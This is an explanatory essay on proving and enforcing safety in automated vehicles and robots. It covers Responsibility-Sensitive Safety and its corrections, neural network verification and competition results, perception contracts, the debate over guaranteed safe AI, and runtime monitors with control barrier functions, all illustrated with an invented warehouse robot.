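Reachability analysis is more suitable for that purpose, and Mehdipour and colleagues call it the most popular verification technique for automated vehicles. Suppose a person is 3 m from the warehouse robot, whose deceleration could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². One second after it starts to react, the robot will have travelled between 1.2 and 1.52 m. The person could be anywhere within 1.6 m of where they started, and therefore as little as 1.4 m from the robot's starting point. The two regions overlap, so the analysis can't prove that the robot is safe. If the deceleration were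 always 2.5 m/s², they would not overlap. A car can repeat such calculations as traffic changes, and researchers have tested this on real vehicles. To save time, the software often computes regions that are slightly too large, so the car may reject some safe plans.

Probabilistic model checking calculates a failure rate that engineers can compare with a target. Suppose the company adds a laser scanner that misses one person in 1,000, independently of the detector. Both would then miss the same person in one encounter in 100 million, or 10⁻⁷ times per hour. That is within the 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour the company has left after hardware failures. But if the scanner misses 1% of the people whom the detector also misses, the rate rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour and the robot fails to meet its target. Engineers can do this calculation by hand, but a model checker becomes useful when the model also includes repairs,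 retries and several robots. It can't determine whether the scanner and the detector fail independently.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of automated driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't prevent the others from hitting it, so RSS aims for an automated car that never causes a crash and is careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

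"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the car behind must keep a distance of at least

d = max(0, vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

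Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car's acceleration during that time is at most a, that the rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the rear car's longest stopping distance, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance.

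In an invented example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 5 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The required distance is

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 m.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car doing this never hits the one in front, provided the front car stays within its assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse.

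*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a contract with a condition and a response. The proof shows that the response avoids a collision if it begins while the condition holds, and treats everything else inside the car as a black box. A manufacturer could therefore use a neural network to plan ordinary driving without including it in the proof, as long as something starts the response while the condition still holds.

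### The argument against validation by miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS partly because they thought that proving safety by driving was hopeless. They put the death rate for human driving at one per million hours and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. They estimate that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which developers would have to repeat after changing even a single line of the planning software.

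In their view, simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts one driving program's crash rate may be wrong about the next program's. A new program might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not include their reaction.

The argument is strong for deaths and for software that changes often. It is weaker for more modest claims, since Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its record on serious injuries with that of human drivers. RSS still requires data because its proof assumes that the car knows where other vehicles are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensors, because independent sensing systems can detect one another's errors. That estimate depends on the systems failing independently, which is very hard to establish for such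 rare failures.

### Checking and correcting the formula

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a case that the RSS formula does not cover. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but they can also collide while both are still braking.

Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s and no acceleration, the formula requires a gap of 21.25 m. But the rear car closes the gap by 5.5 m during its response time and by another 18 m before the speeds match, so it needs 23.5 m. With a gap of 22 m, the cars would crash, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

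Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases. The original proof was correct under its assumption that the front car could brake harder than the rear car was required to. A manufacturer could easily overlook this assumption and apply the formula when, for example, its car follows an old lorry.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a successor to KeYmaera, to prove the rule both for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. They also proved that any distance shorter than the rule requires would allow a collision in the worst case. Their model states the braking condition explicitly, so the theorem is sound, but it doesn't cover the case that Koopman and colleagues found. They left sideways movement to future work.

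Another group extended the approach to intersections. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents a framework for proving that driving strategies at intersections are safe, and reports that a rule derived with the framework was not overly cautious in experiments.

### Parameters decide both safety and usefulness

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, the distance rises from 29 to 34 m if the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and to 54 m if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high b_max makes the assumptions more likely to hold but leads to extremely defensive driving, so they want regulators to set reasonable values.

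Koopman and colleagues show how far apart these values can be by calculating the distance needed at 25 m/s (90 km/h) if the front car can brake at up to 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity).

| Least braking of the rear car | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g, as on ice | 695.3 m |

A car's following distance has to change with road conditions, because keeping almost 700 m from the car in front would be unacceptable on a dry summer road and keeping only 40 m would be dangerous on ice. *VLM-CASE* (2026) repeats this criticism of parameters fixed at the design stage, and cites studies in which values based on average human driving could be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

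Choosing a limit that other cars will "probably" respect does not remove the uncertainty either. Koopman and colleagues write that this "simply buries the problem". They propose dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own limits and proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right set.

The warehouse company could do the same, with a reaction distance of 2.8 m on dry floors and 4.2 m wherever there might be oil. It would then have to find out how often a robot applies the dry-floor rule on an oily floor. Using two distances is more useful than a single proof with an optimistic braking figure, because the company can measure that rate.

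### What researchers verify

Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed formal methods for autonomous robots in 2019. Their examples included a pilotless aircraft, a home-assistance robot and a swarm searching for objects. Two of these researchers also worked on a follow-up, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), which narrowed more than 20,000 search results to 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024.

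Model checking was the most common approach in both surveys. In the newer one, it appeared in 130 papers, while runtime verification appeared in 24 and theorem proving in 18. The share of papers that combined different formal approaches rose from 13% in the earlier survey to 17% in the newer one. Azaiez and colleagues also report more interest in probabilistic methods and in generating plans or controllers directly from a specification.

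Of the 181 papers, 117 described the system with states and transitions, and only 12 used differential equations, the usual mathematics of continuous movement. Most of this research therefore seems to concern what a robot decides, and much less of it concerns physical movement, such as how far the robot slides after it brakes. Only 31 papers applied formal methods to a learned component, although the number of such papers has grown since 2018.

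Azaiez and colleagues warn that their search terms named model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification, which may have inflated the counts for those methods. They also searched different sources from the 2019 survey, so the change from 13% to 17% may not reflect a real trend. A count of papers also does not measure how many robots on the market use software with formally proved properties.

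The main difficulties they mention are large models, unpredictable surroundings and a possible gap between what a proof provides and what regulators expect. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar judgement about cars. It rates formal methods better than simulation and road tests on coverage of scenarios and the cost of checking an updated system, but worse than both on realism.

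### The cost of a proof

The effort required has long limited the use of formal proof. One example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's processor and memory. Its developers, the Trustworthy Systems group, verified 7,500 lines of C code with a proof of 200,000 lines. The project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and a good deal of new research.

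That works out at 300 verified lines per person-year. The warehouse robot's braking rule is tiny by comparison, and a specialist could prove it quickly. A complete planner would be much harder to verify, partly because its designers would have to specify good behaviour around people, whereas a kernel's designers can state exactly which program may use which part of memory.

### What AI-written proofs change

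AI has greatly reduced the human effort of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had Claude Code, a general programming tool not specialised for theorem proving, write complete proofs of lemmas.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) went much further, using many AI agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. This took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 27 for seL4, though the xv6 proof also covers hardware details. The length hardly matters, because a theorem prover checks every step, so people don't have to read the proof.

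Language models can also help prove properties of systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, chose five case studies that existing automatic methods could not solve. The models helped to verify all five and to generate working control solutions for four.

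In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building complete verified programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but the AI agents tested in the summer of 2026 still had difficulty finishing large projects. When they got stuck, they kept working on the proof instead of rewriting the code to make it easier to prove. Developers have since released stronger models, so this limitation may not last.

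Writing the right specification is a more persistent problem. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on real software faults. The agents fixed 85.0% without a formal specification and between 94.0% and 96.2% when given a correct one. Specifications that the agents wrote themselves did not help.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes how such errors can escape a proof. AI agents wrote and verified security software, but one part of an encryption program had a defect because its formal specification did not match the published standard. Standard test data, checks against other programs and human review caught the errors that the proofs had missed. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications. This could work for encryption and perhaps for braking, but not for recognising people.

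The models used in proofs can also be inaccurate. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models often leave out important behaviour and include states that the real system never reaches. AI agents also need expert guidance to decide how much detail to include. Even models written by experts can contain errors. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal processor description that the proof relied on.

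Proofs that take little effort to produce are still valuable, especially for software that changes often. If the warehouse company rewrites its braking controller, an AI agent could try to repair the proof the same day, and if it failed, the company would have a reason to hold back the update. But the agent could not learn from the code that the brakes reach only 1.5 m/s² on an oily floor, so someone would have to measure that by driving a loaded robot across one.

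## Proving properties of neural networks and perception

The braking proof assumes that the detector, which is a neural network, reports everyone in the robot's path by the time they are 2.8 m away. Researchers can now prove some facts about networks with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But the company can't prove this assumption, because nobody knows how to state it mathematically.

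### What a verifier does

A proof about a network has the form "for every input in set X, the output is in set Y". The engineer chooses both sets. A program called a verifier then proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or stops without an answer.

Suppose the warehouse company used a tiny network to control braking. Its inputs are the robot's speed, x₁, and the closeness of the nearest person, x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1. Each of its two neurons adds or subtracts the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU:

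h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The braking command is y = h₁ − h₂. A negative command would make the robot speed up, so the company wants to prove that y is never negative.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, follows the smallest and largest possible values through the network:

1. x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, so h₁ is too.
2. x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
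3. y is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This doesn't prove the property, although the property is true. The method combined the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which can't occur together because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1.

Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Over this range, h₂ is never above the straight line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and h₁ is just x₁ + x₂. It follows that

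y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2,

which is never below −0.5. That is closer, but still not enough.

Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂. If x₁ is smaller, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. y cannot be negative in either case, so the property holds.

An exact solver could split every neuron like this, because the calculation becomes linear once the solver knows which neurons output zero. However, each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Modern verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

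Bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimate. For example, suppose a layer without ReLU turns two values, a and b, into a + b and a − b. If a and b each have a range of width 1, interval bounds give each output a width of 2, and a second such layer brings it to 4. But the second layer's outputs are 2a and 2b, so their true width is 2. After ten layers the calculated range is 32 times as wide as the true range, and after twenty it is about 1,000 times as wide. Loose bounds also leave more neurons undecided, so the verifier has more cases to split.

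### ACAS Xu

Much of this research developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It uses five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, to score five possible advisories, such as a strong left turn. One property to prove is that a network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

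In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and their colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that could check such properties exactly. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex allows neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

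According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), three verifiers have now solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample shows that the network breaks a rule written for it, which does not mean that two aircraft would collide.

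### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported only 16 sets in the main track a year earlier.

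| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows written rules | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

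The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but their more complicated mathematics made them harder to verify. VGG-16 also had some easy problems, in which only a single pixel could change.

A high share of solved problems does not mean that the networks have the tested properties, because finding a counterexample also counts as solving a problem. One set of problems tested whether networks for recognising traffic signs would keep their answers when pixel values changed slightly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 problems, and no verifier proved any of the properties.

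The verifiers themselves can be wrong. Even α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the judges marked incorrect, on a set designed to contain well-hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed verifier gave 94. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so it would be a poor test of whether a verifier reports proofs too readily. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. Such proofs seem essential before anyone relies on verifiers to protect people.

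### The models that drive robots

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. OpenVLA, a 2024 model of this type, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most realistic neural networks cannot be formally verified because they can have billions of parameters. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) adds that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple structures.

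*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a certification method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates in the tests, but at one size of input change it also cut the share of certified cases from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers checked the factor on samples, the result is weaker than a proof.

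Verifying only part of the robot's software may be more practical. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a large model handles the task while a compact network handles safety. The system was trained in simulation and ran on a physical robot without retraining. Only the compact network needs verification, which makes size much less of a problem, but the proof still covers only what that network does with the information it receives.

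### Nobody can write a formula for a person

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power couldn't settle the warehouse company's question, because X would have to be the set of all images that contain a person, defined in terms of pixel values. If the company had such a definition, it could use that as its detector.

ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, so "another aircraft is straight ahead" is a simple condition on those numbers. When the input is a camera image, the network itself has to work out whether an aircraft is straight ahead.

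### Local robustness

Most proofs about image networks therefore start from a photograph that someone has already labelled. The property to be proved, called local robustness, is that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. An engineer can state this property exactly without defining what a person looks like.

This property is useful because a detector that loses a worker under slight camera noise is unreliable. The competition included a simplified object detector that had to keep finding the same object in at least one of its boxes. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

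The detector can be locally robust and still unsafe. If it misses a kneeling worker in a photograph, it may also miss the worker under every pixel change within the limit ε, and it would then count as robust. The proof also doesn't cover the next photograph, in which the worker has turned round and thousands of pixels have changed by far more than ε.

The permitted changes are tiny. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems in one competition set, which was designed with indoor robots in mind and tested the effects of camera movement. The movements were on the scale of a 4,000th of a degree or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the warehouse robot travels in five millionths of a second.

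Engineers can train networks to be more robust, but this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Permitted change per pixel (full range = 1) | Correct on unchanged images | Provably correct despite changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

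Some researchers describe more meaningful changes with a second network that generates images from a few numbers. In one set of competition problems, the numbers include the distance to a car ahead, and the property is that the network being tested estimates roughly the same distance from the generated image. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. Such properties are much closer to what a robot needs, but a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a kneeling worker if the generator never produces one.

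### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois describes how wrong the network may be about the world, rather than describing images, because nobody can specify lane markings pixel by pixel. It is easy, however, to say that a lane detector should estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane to within some error.

Such a rule, called a perception contract, relates the true state of the machine and its surroundings, s, to the network's estimate, ŝ. A simple contract might limit the error to a fixed amount, such as |s − ŝ| ≤ 0.2 m. Mitra and colleagues explain that fixed limits become too restrictive when conditions vary, so their contracts can allow larger errors in some situations.

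Engineers prove that the machine is safe if the perception system satisfies the contract, and they check separately that it does. For the warehouse robot, suppose the contract requires the detector to report everyone in the path and never overstate a distance by more than 10%. The robot must react while the person is still 2.8 m away. At that distance the detector could report up to 3.08 m, so the robot has to brake whenever the reported distance is 3.08 m or less. The braking proof then works as before for a network of any size, because it uses only the contract.

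The second part is harder because a neural network verifier can't prove that the detector satisfies the contract. The contract refers to the person's true position, and the verifier has only the image. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that researchers instead check the contract against recorded data. This requires the true positions, which are easy to get in simulation but more expensive to get in real tests.

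### Lane keeping and landing

The Illinois researchers first used the method for lane keeping, with simulated road vehicles and agricultural robots. They used optimisation to find the contract that best matched the vision system's recorded behaviour, considering only contracts strict enough to guarantee that the vehicle stayed in its lane. They could then prove that a vehicle would not leave its lane as long as its vision system satisfied the contract.

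Lane keeping is a fairly simple problem, in which three numbers describe the vehicle's state. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates, with states of 6 and 12 numbers. It introduces an algorithm that uses both the data and the safety requirement to refine the contract step by step. The analysis identified positions from which, and environmental conditions in which, the aircraft could land safely, as well as conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

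The same procedure can help define an operational design domain. Engineers start with a wide range of lighting conditions and try to find a contract that guarantees safety and fits the data. If they can't, they remove some conditions and try again. Mitra and colleagues report that this produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle that are safe for automated landing. The warehouse company could use it to decide how dim an aisle may be before robots have to stay out.

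In January 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing planned to try the method on an experimental aircraft later that year. In simulations, the method had improved alignment with the runway. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu said that one of the biggest challenges was working out the uncertainty in the estimates themselves, and that "most errors happen when we do things that we think we know."

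### How strong the contract's evidence is

The argument is no stronger than the evidence that the network satisfies its contract. If the warehouse company checked a million independent encounters and found no violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate would still be 30 times the company's target for dangerous failures. The company can tolerate only one violation in 50 million encounters. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, it would need 150 million encounters without a violation, which would take the fleet twelve and a half years.

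Engineers can use probabilities instead of a single yes-or-no contract. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The researchers measured how often the neural network confused one position with another, built these error rates into a model of the aircraft, and used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway. They also calculated confidence intervals because the error rates came from a limited set of images.

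This gives the failure probability that a safety target requires, but the result depends heavily on how errors are related over time. Suppose the warehouse detector misses a nearby person in 1% of images, and the robot takes five images before it is too late to brake. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the person in all five images once in 10 billion encounters. If it always misses workers in dark overalls and never misses anyone else, it does so once in 100 encounters. The first result is far below the target and the second is far above it. The error rate per image is 1% in both cases, so a confidence interval around that rate cannot be used to tell which result is right.

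### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers also disagree about whether proofs could make AI systems safe more generally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Its approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The guarantee can be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

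They consider testing insufficient because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

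The main objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the world, not to the world itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, quotes critics who illustrate this with NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Critics also doubt that anyone could measure the state of the world in enough detail to begin the calculation.

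Defenders of this approach reply that a model can be true without being precise. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The braking proof already uses an upper limit of this kind for people's walking speed. A monitor can also check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a more cautious controller if they don't.

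One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that models like this can be both true and informative enough to be useful. That is too sweeping for braking distances but seems right about the detector. The only assumption about the detector's errors that is certain to hold is that it might miss anyone at any time. To be safe under that assumption, the robot would have to treat every aisle as occupied and would never move. The critic also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This argument is weak, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is a good reason to monitor them.

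Dalrymple and colleagues offer three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The warehouse robot makes 18,000 decisions an hour, so even an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 98.2% chance of a safe hour. To reach the company's target, ε would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify such a figure.

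They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument doesn't apply to a warehouse robot, which can injure someone without planning anything. Finally, they answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can test an assumption once they have written it down, but the assumption may still be false.

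*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* makes a narrower case for proofs. It proposes combining a verified operating system kernel, the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and measured sensor failure rates to build a car that doesn't cause crashes. One commenter objected that the rules barely deal with pedestrians and assume that they behave responsibly too.

Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, replied that this method deals well with known hazards but not with unfamiliar ones. A car has to recognise when it is seeing something new to be cautious at the right moments, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved," he wrote. The post's author agreed with the general claim but defended the narrower goal, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title.

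Dietterich also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. By that standard, the laser scanner would help the warehouse company more than a longer proof about its detector, because the company could use a cardboard box to start testing the assumption that the scanner registers every solid object above a certain height.

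## Enforcing a safety limit while the system runs

The assumptions behind a proof can fail while the machine is running. A runtime monitor is a component that watches the machine and triggers a safe response when the machine is about to break a limit. It can make it possible to use a controller that nobody can prove safe, provided that something simpler can override the controller in time.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. In less than ten seconds the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only the aircraft's state, a map of the terrain and a recovery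 manoeuvre. Because it didn't need a model of why the aircraft was diving, the same method could also protect an aircraft from a faulty autopilot.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call one common version of this arrangement the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system, a monitor checks for danger, and a switch transfers control to a simple, verified backup when necessary. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated flight controller with a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

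The standards organisation ASTM based its 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, on this approach and revised the standard in 2021. The table applies the standard's components to the invented warehouse robot, with a laser scanner added.

| F3269 component | Invented warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Complex function, which needs no full assurance | Neural-network detector and route planner |
| Input manager, which checks incoming data | Rejects old or impossible scanner readings |
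| Safety monitor | Compares the distance to the nearest object with a limit |
| Switch | Disconnects the planner from the motors |
| Recovery function | Full braking |

The supervising components need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The robot's scanner, monitor, switch and brakes would therefore have to meet SIL 2, but its detector would not. Nagarajan and colleagues also require a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe wherever the complex function operates. If the scanner only faces forwards, the company has to add another at the back or prevent the robot from reversing.

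ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists faster updates among the benefits of a monitor, because developers can change the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This would suit a company that retrains its detector every quarter. But a monitor also adds parts that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

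### Deciding when to switch

Designers start by defining the safe set, which contains only states from which the machine can still avoid harm. This excludes some states where nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but is going to. According to the stopping-distance proof, the warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s needs 2.08 m between itself and a person walking towards it.

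Next, they calculate when to switch. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state one step later and lets the command through only if that state is in the safe set. For the warehouse robot, this gives the same 2.8 m reaction distance as the braking proof.

An aircraft's safe set is much harder to calculate in advance. The F-16's system therefore keeps predicting the path of its recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. This takes less preparation, but predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

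The backup controller also needs checking. It must keep the machine safe while bringing it to a state it can maintain, such as standing still. One approach is to verify the controller thoroughly, which is practical for brakes. Another is to check every plan the controller proposes and keep the last one that passed, so the machine can follow that plan if the controller fails to find a new safe one. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, because the guarantee comes from the check.

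Finally, designers have to limit the delay. The robot and the person approach each other at up to 3.6 m/s, so every extra tenth of a second shrinks the gap between them by up to 0.36 m. If an overloaded computer took 0.5 s to respond instead of 0.2 s, the robot would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it reached the person. A common precaution is a "heartbeat", a regular signal from each component. If the signal stops, the robot should brake without waiting for the monitor.

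### Control barrier functions

A switch might make the robot alternate abruptly between full speed and full braking near the limit, which would wear out its brakes and could throw off its load. A filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the planner's command only as much as safety requires. Researchers have tried this method on a fighter jet (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

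Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it must fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner wanted.

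For the warehouse robot, the braking proof provides a suitable function:

h = d − v²/(2b) − Vv/b.

As before, d is the distance to the person, v the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration and V the person's maximum speed. If u is the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, and the person walks straight at it, then

dh/dt = −(v + V)(1 + u/b).

With α(h) = kh, where k is a constant the engineers choose, the defining inequality becomes

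u ≤ b(kh/(v + V) − 1).

Full braking (u = −b) makes dh/dt zero, so a moving robot in the safe set always has at least one permitted command. The table shows how hard the robot must brake at 2 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Braking required, k = 2 per second | Braking required, k = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | None | None |
| 3.5 m | 0.5 m/s² | None |
| 2.8 m | 1.5 m/s² | None |
| 2.5 m | 1.9 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
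| 2.08 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

With a low k, the robot slows down early and gently, while a high k lets it work closer to people but makes it brake more sharply. The inequality assumes continuous control, but the robot makes a decision only every 0.2 s. At top speed, k can therefore be no higher than 5, or h could fall below zero between decisions.

Choosing h is the hard part. Using the distance d alone would not work, though it would be simpler, because accelerating or braking does not change the distance immediately. The command u would then not appear in the inequality, and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

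### Making the controller supply the evidence

All of this assumes that the monitor receives a correct distance. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a car's monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and catch real dangers in a wide range of conditions. They doubt that a monitor can meet all three requirements if it has to interpret the sensor data itself.

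Snow, for example, reflects the beams of a laser scanner. A simple monitor that ignores scattered reflections might overlook a motorcycle, while one that reacts to them would brake for snow on an empty road. An algorithm that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles could solve this, but it would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

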